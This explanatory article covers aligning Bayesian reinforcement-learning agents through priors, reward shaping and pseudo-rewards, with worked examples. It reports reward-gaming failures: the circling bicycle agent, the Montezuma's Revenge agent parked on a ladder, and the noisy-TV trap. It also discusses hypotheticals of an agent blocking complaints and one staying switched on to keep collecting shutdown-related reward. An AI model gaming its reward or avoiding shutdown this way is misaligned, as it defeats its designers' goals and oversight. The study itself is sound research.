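# Reward shaping and priors as means of aligning Bayesian agents

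## What is a Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent, and what can its designer set?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and learns to maximize its total reward. A Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the worlds it might be in. It updates that distribution by Bayes' rule as it gains experience, and it picks the actions with the highest expected reward under its current distribution. The approach has roots in the control theory of the 1960s. Researchers use it today both to build algorithms and to model how an ideal learner would act.

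Aligning such an agent means getting it to do what its designer actually wants. The designer can try to do this by choosing the prior, adding to the reward, or building an agent whose prior is about the designer's own values. All three approaches use the same few mathematical tools.

### Rewards and returns

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every state.

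Since the process may run for ever, a plain sum of rewards may be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward a little more the later it comes. The discounted total is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy is one whose value no other policy beats.

From here on, the example is a delivery robot that chooses each day between a short route, with a reward of 10, and a long route, with a reward of 8. Its discount factor is 0.9. The short route disturbs the residents along it, which the designer minds but the reward does not reflect.

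This is a very small MDP, with one state (the depot in the morning) and two actions, each of which leads back to that state. Taking the short route every day has a return of 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, which sums to 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. Taking the long route every day has a return of 80. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) measures how far ahead an agent looks by its effective horizon, the stretch of time that holds all but a chosen small share of the discount weight. At γ = 0.9 the first 29 days hold 95% of the weight, so the robot plans about a month ahead, and next year's rewards have almost no effect on its plans.

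The absolute size of the rewards means nothing here. Rewards of 5 and 4, or of 110 and 108, would rank the robot's policies in the same order, because multiplying every reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to all of them leaves the optimal policies alone. (Potential-based shaping, which the next section takes up, is a much more useful kind of addition with the same property.)

### The prior and Bayes' rule

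An agent that knew T and R would only have to plan. A learning agent doesn't know them, and a Bayesian one represents its ignorance as a prior p(M) over the possible MDPs M. After a history h of states, actions and rewards, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(M | h) = p(h | M) · p(M) / p(h)

Here p(h | M) is the probability that world M would have produced that history, given the agent's actions, and p(h) is the same probability averaged over all the worlds in the prior. Each candidate world therefore gains or loses weight according to how probable it made what the agent saw.

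Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of an online shop that must learn which products to suggest to its customers. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the first, customers buy a suggested product half the time, and in the second, one time in ten. With even prior odds, one purchase raises the probability of the first world to 5/6, and a second raises it to 25/26. If the prior probability of the first world had been one in a hundred, the same two purchases would have raised it to about 20%. A prior of zero would have stayed at zero after any number of purchases, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence.

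When there are more than a handful of possible worlds, the designer needs a compact way to write down the prior. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a common one, which is to write it as counts of imaginary past observations. A shop that starts with 1 imaginary purchase and 9 imaginary refusals expects the next customer to buy with probability 1/10, and after one real purchase it expects 2/11, about 18%. A shop that starts with 100 and 900 also expects 1/10, but one real purchase raises that only to 10.1%. By choosing the counts, the designer sets both what the agent expects at first and how much evidence it takes to change that expectation.

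Designers can also use priors to steer an agent in other ways. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) mentions priors that make an agent optimistic or pessimistic about states it has never visited, and priors built for the worst case. But in the usual set-up, as in *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013), the designer fixes the sets of possible states, actions and rewards before choosing any probabilities. The prior covers only worlds that those sets can describe, so it assigns no probability at all, high or low, to features they leave out.

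### Why a Bayes-optimal agent plans its own learning

Every learner must choose between using what it knows and finding out more. Many algorithms handle this with a separate rule, such as occasionally taking a random action. A fully Bayesian agent needs no such rule, because it can treat what it would learn from an action as one of that action's consequences.

For example, in this subsection only, the robot has a third route that it has never tried. Its prior assigns probability 0.2 to the route giving a reward of 15 every day and 0.8 to it giving 5 every day, and one trip will reveal which is true. The expected reward of a trip is 7. A robot that compared only expected rewards under its present belief would never take this route, because it expects 10 from another.

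That comparison ignores how the robot can use what it learns from trying the route. If the reward turns out to be 15, the robot can take the route every day from then on; if it is 5, the robot goes back to the short route and has lost 5 only once. From the second day on, its expected daily reward is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Trying the route once and then taking whichever route is better has an expected return of 7 + 0.9 × 110 = 106, compared with 100 for always taking the short route.

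The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, turns this reasoning into a definition. Duff gave it its usual form in 2002. The trick is to enlarge the state so that it includes everything the agent has observed. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, write the enlarged state as a pair ⟨s, h⟩, the physical state together with the history. The reward for an action in ⟨s, h⟩ is the reward that the posterior p(M | h) leads the agent to expect, and the transition probabilities are likewise averages under the posterior. Ignorance about the world then turns into ordinary chance. In the robot's BAMDP, a first trip down the third route leads with probability 0.2 to the state "at the depot, having seen the route pay 15" and with probability 0.8 to "at the depot, having seen it pay 5". The best attainable value obeys the same kind of recursion as in any MDP:

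V(s, h) = max over a of [ R(s, h, a) + γ · E V(s′, h′) ]

where E takes the average over what the agent may see next, and h′ is the old history with that observation added. Because h′ appears on the right-hand side, the value of an action includes the value of what the agent will have learned by taking it. Lidayan and colleagues put it as a requirement on the optimal policy: it "must plan through its own learning".

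A policy that is optimal in the BAMDP is Bayes-optimal. It has the highest expected return under the agent's own prior, after accounting for the return lost while learning. In the example, a robot told the truth about the third route before the first day would have an expected return of 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 100 = 110. The expected return is 106 for the robot that has to find out, so having to learn lowers it by 4.

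The Bayes-optimal policy depends on the agent's own prior. If the prior probability of the good route is cut from 20% to 5%, the plan to try it is worth 97.75, so the robot always stays on the short route. This is still Bayes-optimal, but the robot may be wrong forever because it never collects the observation that would correct it. Leike proves a more general result. If the true environment has some prior probability, a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the truth, but its estimates for policies it doesn't follow are not guaranteed to.

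Computing a Bayes-optimal policy is hard because the number of enlarged states can grow exponentially with time. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that if every state can follow every other, an MDP with |S| states has |S|ᵗ reachable enlarged states after t steps. With ten physical states, that is a million after six steps. Practical systems therefore approximate the policy, so theorems about Bayes-optimal agents describe them only roughly.

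### AIXI, the limiting case

The priors discussed so far cover a small family of environments that someone specified by hand. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, instead assigns nonzero probability to every computable environment.

States drop out of the picture at this point, because nothing says that an arbitrary environment is Markov. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which is an observation plus a reward. An environment ν is any rule that gives the probability of the next percept after any history and action. AIXI predicts with a weighted sum over all of them, the universal mixture:

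ξ(e | a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e | a)

Here e is a sequence of percepts, a is the corresponding sequence of actions, and the sum runs over every environment in the class. The class contains the computable environments and also those whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. The weight w(ν) is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Equivalently, ξ is the probability that a universal computer prints those percepts when its program is a series of random coin flips and its input is the agent's actions. AIXI is the agent that follows a Bayes-optimal policy for ξ.

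Theorists care about AIXI because its failures can't be blamed on too little computing power or too narrow a set of hypotheses. AIXI has unlimited computing power by definition. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI* that Bayesian agents typically do well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. This is a weak assumption when the hypotheses include every computable environment; Leike observes that the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable. A designer therefore can't count on more computing power or a broader set of hypotheses to fix AIXI's failures.

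Nobody can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter show that it is not even limit computable, meaning that no ordinary program can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on AIXI's choice. Part of the difficulty is detecting when two actions have exactly the same value, even though the choice between them then doesn't matter. An agent that only has to be within some small ε of optimal is limit computable, but there is no way to tell when its provisional answer has become good enough.

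AIXI's universal prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length, so there is a large family of universal priors. The family includes dogmatic priors, under which the agent keeps to a chosen policy because it expects zero reward forever after any deviation. AIXI also models the agent as outside its environment, interacting with it only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a chess program but an idealisation for a robot, whose processor is part of the world it acts on.

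### Belief, reward, objective and values

Much confusion about aligning Bayesian agents comes from failing to distinguish what the agent believes, what reward it receives, what objective its designer built it to maximise, and what the designer values. Here is each of the four for the delivery robot.

| | For the delivery robot | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How it expects each route to turn out | The designer writes the prior; experience turns it into the posterior |
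| Reward | 10 for the short route, 8 for the long one | The designer writes the reward function, or chooses the person or device that issues the reward |
| Objective | The expected discounted total of those rewards, with γ = 0.9 | The designer writes it |
| Designer's values | The deliveries, and residents left in peace | The designer already has them |

Evidence can correct a false belief, but a reward is just a number the agent receives. A reward of 10 can be a bad choice of number, but within the model it is neither true nor false.

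The reward and the objective are easier to confuse, since people often call both "the reward". Two robots could have the same rewards and the same prior about the third route, but discount factors of 0.9 and 0.7. The first tries the route and the second never does, because the break-even point is 0.75. They maximise different objectives even though their rewards are the same. A designer can depart further from the standard objective, as with the knowledge-seeking agents Leike describes, which ignore their rewards and act only to learn about the environment.

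There is also a gap between the objective and the designer's values. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write r\* for the reward function that would express the designer's preferences exactly and r̂ for the proxy that the agent optimises. They distinguish the two because real preferences are too complex to write out in full.

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a received number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions that a set of preferences must meet for this to be true. Four of the five are the classical axioms of expected-utility theory. The fifth requires that putting the same first step in front of two possible futures scales the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on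 that step. A designer can express preferences as a reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount that may vary from step to step, if and only if those preferences meet all five conditions.

Some ordinary goals violate the independence axiom, under which mixing two plans with a third in the same proportion cannot reverse the preference between them. One such goal is to make as much profit as possible while keeping average pollution under a cap. A clean plan with modest profit beats a more profitable plan that exceeds the cap. But mixing each plan half and half with a third that pollutes very little may bring the dirtier plan's average pollution under the cap, so that it wins.

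Bowling and colleagues also consider the case where a designer has the preferences and a separate agent does the maximising. In their setting, the designer can observe things that the agent does not. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis start from the finding that a designer can do better by giving an agent with limited abilities goals that differ from the designer's own.

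The designer sets the prior, the reward function and the objective directly, but controls the posterior only partly, because it also depends on what the agent observes. The agent's behaviour follows from all of these together. The designer's values affect the agent only as far as the designer manages to express them in one of its settings, most obviously the reward function. The standard agent takes whatever reward function it is given as its goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the reward function as an observation about what the designer wants, which requires an agent with a different objective and a prior over values.

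## Which additions to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A reward that comes only on arrival is hard to learn from, because an agent that steers at random at first may never arrive. So in their first experiments they also rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, slides on a later paper of the same name, quotes their explanation that they had rewarded progress towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent could therefore collect reward on every lap without losing any when it turned back.

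Klassen illustrates the problem with a short road that has a goal at the end. Every step gives a reward of −1, except the last step, into the goal, which gives 100. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back again earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever earns more than it could by reaching the goal.

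Subtracting 3 from the reward for each step away from the goal fixes the problem. A step forward and a step back then give a total reward of −2, as they did before the bonus was added, and the agent still gets a hint about which way to go.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer picks any function φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to every state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

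F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

A policy is optimal with this extra term if and only if it is optimal without it. This theorem holds for every φ, even a poorly chosen one.

Klassen proves this with the recursion for optimal values, but adding up the rewards along a path is quicker. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The extra rewards, discounted, come to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

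The γφ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γφ(s₁) in the second, the γ²φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀφ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, so the total is −φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The gaps between them also stay the same, so a policy that was nearly optimal is still nearly optimal.

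The leftover term γᵀφ(s_T) matters if the task ends, because its size depends on when and where the agent finishes. Setting the final state's potential to zero removes this term. The cancellation also requires φ to be fixed, or at least to have the same value for a state when the agent leaves it as when it arrived. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee assumes a potential that stays fixed over time, whereas in current systems the information used for shaping often changes during training.

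Adding a constant to every reward, the harmless change from the previous section, is a special case of potential-based shaping. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −1,000 in every state adds −900 + 1,000 = 100 to each reward.

Conversely, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based term or multiplying by a positive constant may make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, suppose an agent in state s can go to the finish directly or through a waypoint w, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for reaching w. A potential-based term would add the same total to both routes, but this bonus adds 3 only to the route through w. If the task's own reward is 2 for the direct route and 0 for the route through w, the direct route is better, but with the bonus the agent receives 3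 by going through w and only 2 by going directly.

Cutting the bonus to 1 makes the agent choose correctly in this task, but it still chooses wrongly in a task where going straight is better by half a point. Any difference between the bonuses on two routes, however small, will make the agent choose wrongly in some task where the route with the smaller bonus is better by even less.

And if no such difference exists, the bonus was potential-based all along. To see this, set the potential of the finish to zero, and let φ(s) for every other state be minus the bonus for going straight from s to the finish. If the detour through w always adds the same total as going straight, then

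F(s, w) + γF(w, finish) = F(s, finish)

and rearranging this gives F(s, w) = γφ(w) − φ(s).

The converse concerns additions that must leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. A designer who knows the task can safely use others. For example, a bonus of 3 does not change the best behaviour where going straight earns 20. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

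### Trying to correct the delivery robot

The delivery robot earns a reward of 10 a day on the short route and 8 on the long one, but its designer wants it to take the long route to avoid disturbing residents. The obvious fix is a penalty of 3 a day on the short route. This lowers the short route's daily reward to 7 and its discounted total from 100 to 70, while the long route's total stays at 80, so the robot takes the long route.

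A potential-based term cannot change the robot's choice of route. The robot's world has only one state, the depot in the morning, so the designer has only one potential to choose. Setting it to 30 adds 0.9 × 30 − 30 = −3 to each day's reward on both routes. The daily reward is now 7 on the short route and 5 on the other, so the robot still takes the short route. The totals are 70 and 50, each lower by the depot's potential of 30, in line with the proof.

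A more detailed model doesn't help. Suppose each trip takes two steps, out along the street and back to the depot, with a discount of 0.9 between steps. The designer gives the short street a potential of −3 and everything else zero. The robot loses 2.7 in reward when it enters the street and gains 3 when it leaves. Because the gain comes one step later, it is worth 2.7 when the robot chooses a street, so the loss and the gain cancel.

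Potential-based shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best, so it preserves a good reward but can't correct a bad one. Any addition that does change the robot's choice creates a new reward, which the designer also has to get right. A penalty of 1.5 would leave the short route ahead. A penalty of 3 would make the robot take the long route, which is correct if disturbing the residents really lowers the short route's value to the designer by 3 a day. If it lowers that value by only 1, the short route is worth 9 to the designer, and the penalty sends the robot on a detour worth 8. If roadworks later cut the long route's reward to 6, the robot will go back to the short route. Whether that is right again depends on whether 3 was the correct penalty. The designer could instead penalise the robot for each complaint that reaches it, but then the robot would gain by blocking complaints, a problem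 discussed in a later section.

The flat penalty may well be the designer's best option, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

### Shaping as a first guess

Potential-based shaping does change how quickly an agent learns. In one of the 1999 experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. An attempted move towards the goal therefore makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress on average, so the reward still to come can be estimated as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. This estimate serves as the potential. It is −12.5 ten squares from the goal and −11.25 nine squares away, so a step closer earns 1.25 in shaping, or 0.25 once the step's own reward of −1 is included.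 A step away from the goal comes to −2.25. The agent therefore gets useful feedback from its first move, before it has found the goal, and Ng and colleagues found that potentials of this kind could cut learning time substantially.

The ideal potential would be the optimal value function, which gives the expected return from each state under the best policy, though a designer who already knew this function would have little need to train the agent. With this potential, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task would be zero, so the agent could identify the best action from the expected reward of a single step.

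Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how the potential has this effect. The proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values, each an estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. After every step, the algorithm moves one entry part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best entry for the next state.

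Wiewiora compares two such learners that have the same experiences. The first gets the shaping reward. The second gets no shaping reward, but its table starts with φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Wiewiora shows that both learners make the same corrections to their tables at every step.

Suppose φ is 5 in the current state and 10 in the next, γ is 0.9, and the step itself gives no reward. The first learner's table starts at zero, so its error is the shaping reward, 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. The second learner expected 5 and reaches a state it values at 10, so its error is also 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. Both raise their entry by the same fraction of 4. The second table stays higher than the first by φ(s) throughout, and since that amount is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect which action looks best. The two learners therefore behave identically under any action-selection rule that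 depends only on the differences between Q-values, as almost all rules in use do.

In effect, potential-based shaping gives the learner a first guess about how good each state is, which experience then overwrites. This guess is a belief only in a loose sense, because a Q-value is a single number, not a probability distribution. It also has no equivalent of the online shop's imaginary purchases, which determined how much evidence it would take to change the shop's expectations. This kind of shaping is a weak way to instil values because, if the learner keeps trying every action, the designer's first guess eventually stops affecting its behaviour. The next section discusses what shaping does to an agent that plans its own learning.

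The theorem covers which policy is best but not how long the agent takes to find it, and a bad first guess at the Q-values can still make learning slow. Wiewiora notes that when the initial Q-values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal once. With optimistic initial values in a deterministic environment, the time is only polynomial.

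### Should a limited agent have its designer's reward?

Many agents never find an optimal policy. They plan only a few steps ahead, or they run out of training time. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg argued in papers from 2009 and 2010 that for such agents the designer should treat the reward as one more setting to tune. The designer has some measure of success. The optimal reward is whichever reward function R leads this particular agent to do best by that measure:

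R° = the R that maximises E[ designer's return from an agent that learns from R ]

where E averages over the environments the agent might face. If the agent can always find an optimal policy, no reward beats the designer's own. If it can't, another reward may do better.

The third route from the previous section pays 15 a day with probability 0.2 and 5 a day with probability 0.8, and the robot can only find out which by trying it. In this example, the designer cares only about those payments. A robot that plans a month ahead tries the route, because what it learns may be worth a lot later. A robot that plans only one day ahead compares an expected 7 with a certain 10 and never goes. With a bonus of 6 for the first trip, the short-sighted robot expects 13, makes the trip, and then sticks with whichever route turned out to pay more. Its expected return by the designer's measure, which excludes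 the bonus, rises from 100 to 106, so the robot serves the designer better because its reward differs from the designer's.

Potential-based terms can also help a short-sighted agent. When the agent plans only T steps ahead, the terms don't fully cancel, and the leftover γᵀφ(s_T) makes it favour plans that end in states with a high potential.

Something similar may have happened in evolution. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) mentions that biologists use this idea to explain why desires for food and play seem to be built in, although these desires affect genetic fitness only indirectly.

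However, the bonus can lower the designer's return if it is paid for every trip down the third route and not just the first. The designer wanted the trip as a way to find out what the route pays, but a repeated bonus rewards the trip itself. If the route turns out to pay 5, the robot receives 11 a day for taking it, more than the 10 from the short route, so it never goes back. The designer's expected return falls to 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 50 = 70, compared with 100 with no bonus.

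### When a means becomes an end

Marklund and colleagues built an example in which a very small mistake of this kind is enough to do serious damage. Its three states are a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. The terminal goal is what the human actually wants, and the instrumental goal is a stepping stone that is unpleasant in itself. At each step the agent can choose to move or to stay. If it tries to move on from the common state, it succeeds only with a small probability ε. From the instrumental goal, moving always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always drops back to the common state.

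A policy's score here is its average reward per step. Let M = 100 and ε = 1/100. The best possible policy is to always move. The agent then spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two, so it earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which averages −1 per step.

Now suppose that whoever writes the reward mixes up how good a state is in itself with how good it is to be there. The second quantity is the state's value, which includes the rewards still to come. Marklund and colleagues write the resulting proxy reward, up to a change of scale or a constant, as

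r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward, V is the value under the best policy, and β is the degree of confusion between them. With the numbers above and β = 0.05, the three states look like this:

| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state | Proxy reward at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

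The instrumental goal has nearly the same value as the terminal goal because it is one certain step away from it. A 5% share of value therefore raises its reward from −1 to 3.9, still far below the terminal goal's 99.95. But an agent that moves on collects each of these rewards only once every 102 steps, an average of about 1.02 per step, whereas an agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects 3.9 at every step. The agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst available. For these values of M and ε, staying becomes optimal under the proxy once β passes about 0.02. The general theorem is that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the same thing happens once M is large enough and ε small enough.

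V, the function that ruins the proxy, is also the ideal potential for potential-based shaping. If the designer had used it as a potential, the agent would have gained 97.1 for reaching the instrumental goal and nothing more for staying there, and it would have lost the potential on returning to the common state. Staying would still have earned −1 per step. The designer's knowledge that the instrumental goal is a good place to be therefore does harm when the agent is rewarded for every step it spends there, but not when it is rewarded for arriving and penalised for going back.

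Such a proxy can arise when a reward function is learned from human preferences. A common method is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and fit a reward to their choices, assuming that they tend to choose the clip with more reward. But people also consider where a clip is heading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by the value of the state each one leads to, then with enough comparisons the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. This is complete confusion (β = 1), and with ε = 1/100, an M only slightly above 1 is then enough for the agent to get stuck. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value.

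Something like this seems to have happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get past a ladder to reach a key. Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on the game in 2018 with a learned reward. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Finishing the level ends the game, but the agent could keep collecting the learned reward at the top of the ladder. Marklund and colleagues also suggest a stranger case, in which the human's goal is for the agent to shut down. If the reward treated means as ends, the agent would be rewarded for steps towards shutting down, and it could keep collecting that reward only by staying switched on.

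The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that rewards learned in practice won't be an exact mixture of r and V. They identify two features that make an environment dangerous: the agent can't return often to high-reward states, and it can linger in states with high value but reward well below average. In an environment without these features, a good deal of confusion may do little harm.

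This doesn't refute the argument for optimal rewards. Singh and his co-authors would have the designer choose a reward by how well the agent then performs on the designer's own measure, and a reward that strands the agent on a ladder would fail that test. But the test covers only the agent and the environments the designer has tried. A bonus that helps a weak planner up the ladder may keep a stronger one there, because the stronger one works out that it can collect the bonus repeatedly.

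*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes how a designer can try to prevent this confusion while learning the reward. The designer assumes that people judge a clip by its reward plus the value of the state where it ends, and fits reward and value as separate functions to the same choices. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating them perfectly may be too difficult, and in the example above an error of about 2% is already too large.

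## What does shaping do to an agent that plans its own learning?

Potential-based shaping helps a Q-learner by giving it a first guess about how good each state is. A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't need this guess, because it has a prior and plans its own learning. An extra reward can't improve its behaviour by the standard of the original reward and prior, and may make it worse.

Real learners only roughly approximate a Bayes-optimal agent, so extra rewards, called pseudo-rewards, can help them. Lidayan and colleagues use the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) to work out when these rewards help and when they mislead. Many popular pseudo-rewards depend on the past. A novelty bonus for entering a room, for example, shrinks with each visit, so it isn't a function of the current state and action, and the classical theory doesn't cover it. In a BAMDP, the state includes the whole history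 h, including the number of past visits, so every pseudo-reward can be written as an ordinary shaping term F(h). This includes the general-purpose bonuses for novelty or surprise that researchers call "intrinsic motivation".

A learning algorithm is also an ordinary policy in a BAMDP, because it maps the history so far to an action. Lidayan and colleagues show that the return it loses compared with a Bayes-optimal agent is the discounted sum of the losses from each action it takes. A pseudo-reward therefore helps when it shifts the algorithm's estimates towards actions with a higher BAMDP value.

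### The caterpillar and the bush

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a BAMDP state into two parts. The value of opportunity, V(s, h₀), is the value of being in physical state s with no information beyond the prior. The value of information, V(s, h) − V(s, h₀), is how much the agent's observations have changed that value.

In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed next to a bush. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21 at every step. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, so the bush has only a 10% chance of being better. If it is better, eating there gives 150, and otherwise it gives nothing. Moving between the plants gives a reward of −5, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

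Eating the weed forever is worth 21 / 0.05 = 420. If the caterpillar moves to the bush and finds food, it can stay there, which is worth 150 / 0.05 = 3,000. If it finds none, it pays 5 to go back to the weed. The value of being at the bush, just before the first bite, is therefore

0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × (0 − 0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 420) ≈ 637

and the trip as a whole is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 ≈ 600. The Bayes-optimal caterpillar goes.

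Moving to the bush teaches the caterpillar nothing, so the rise in value from 600 to 637 is entirely value of opportunity. The first bite changes only what the caterpillar knows. If there is food, the value rises to 3,000, and the value of information is 2,363. If there is none, the value drops to 394, and the value of information is −243. Under this definition, information can have negative value even when it helps the caterpillar act better.

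Many standard algorithms, including Q-learning and policy-gradient methods, act roughly as if their present beliefs will never change. A caterpillar using such an algorithm compares fixed plans. Eating the weed forever is worth 420, and moving to the bush for good is worth −5 + 0.95 × 300 = 280, so it never leaves the weed. It has the odds right but ignores that it could change its plan after the first bite. Even at the bush, it would value a bite at only 15 + 0.95 × 394 ≈ 389, because it expects to go back to the weed whatever it finds. (Lidayan and colleagues print 369, an arithmetic slip.) A pseudo-reward for gaining information could supply the missing 248.

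### When a bonus tracks the wrong thing

Other pseudo-rewards correct a poor first estimate of opportunity. For example, a learner doesn't know that being near the goal is valuable if it has never reached it, or that a cliff edge is dangerous if it has never fallen. The pseudo-reward stands in for part of the true value, and it misleads the agent where it differs from that part.

| Pseudo-reward | What it stands in for | Where it misleads |
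|---|---|---|
| Penalty for unpredictable events | The low value of dangerous places | A driverless taxi avoids Times Square because it can't predict the adverts |
| Bonus for unpredictable events | The value of new information | The agent watches a television that changes channel at random |
| Bonus for rarely visited states | The value of new information | The agent watches a television with endless new channels |
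| Bonus for varied actions | The value of trying more things | The agent acts too randomly to get anywhere new |

The best-known failure is the "noisy TV", a television that changes channel at random. A method called Curiosity rewards an agent for its model's error in predicting what happens next. Normally the error shrinks as the model improves, and the agent moves on. But no model can predict a random channel, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching. Watching lengthens the agent's history but doesn't help it earn more of its original reward, so the value of information is zero.

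Lidayan and colleagues reproduced this in a row of eight states with a reward only at the far end. Near the start, a "watch TV" action moved the agent at random between two of the states. With a large enough Curiosity bonus, a Q-learner reliably learned to watch TV and collected almost none of the real reward.

### A bonus computed from the posterior

A Bayesian agent can do better than rewarding surprise, because its posterior records what it doesn't yet know. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that updates its beliefs after every step but plans as if they were fixed, using the average of the worlds it considers possible. They add a bonus for each action:

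bonus = β_R × (uncertainty about the action's reward) + β_P × (uncertainty about where it leads)

Both uncertainties are standard deviations under the agent's beliefs. Those for the different possible next states are combined into one number. They measure the agent's ignorance about the world rather than randomness in it, so an agent that has learned how likely each picture is on the noisy television gets almost no bonus for watching, however unpredictable the next picture is.

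For example, the delivery robot expects 7 a day from its untried third route (15 with probability 0.2, otherwise 5), with a standard deviation of 4. With β_R = 1 the bonus is 4, so the robot values the route at 11, more than the 10 from the short route, and tries it. After one trip it knows what the route yields, and the bonus drops to zero. The robot therefore doesn't get stuck on a bad route, as it did with the permanent bonus in the previous section.

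Sorg and colleagues prove that if the true world is drawn from the agent's prior and the constants are suitable, an agent of this kind will, with high probability, act nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps. The limit is polynomial in several quantities, including the number of samples the agent needs before its posterior settles. If the agent knows that the world is deterministic, the posterior settles after one try of each action in each state.

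One test of the posterior-based bonus used Hunt the Wumpus, a game set in a dark 4 × 4 cave. The agent has one life and one arrow. It can smell the monster from a neighbouring square and feel a breeze next to a pit. Killing the monster gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives -0.01. Every agent had the correct prior and updated it correctly. Over 500 games, the agent with the posterior-based bonus averaged 0.508. Agents whose bonus depended only on how often they had tried an action averaged 0.293 or less, and an agent with no bonus averaged 0.266. The posterior-based bonus did better because a breeze in one square changes the probability of a pit in several others, which a count of visits can't reflect. In a simpler test where the prior had no such structure, it did about as well as the count-based bonuses.

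The bonus is still a reward that the task doesn't contain. Sorg and colleagues report that their agent sometimes went on locating pits after it already knew where the monster was. The robot can also explore too much if the designer makes the bonus too large. When the third route has only a 5% chance of being good, the Bayes-optimal robot doesn't try it, but with β_R = 3 the bonus raises the route's apparent value from 5.5 to about 12, so the robot tries it.

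### Potentials over everything the agent has seen

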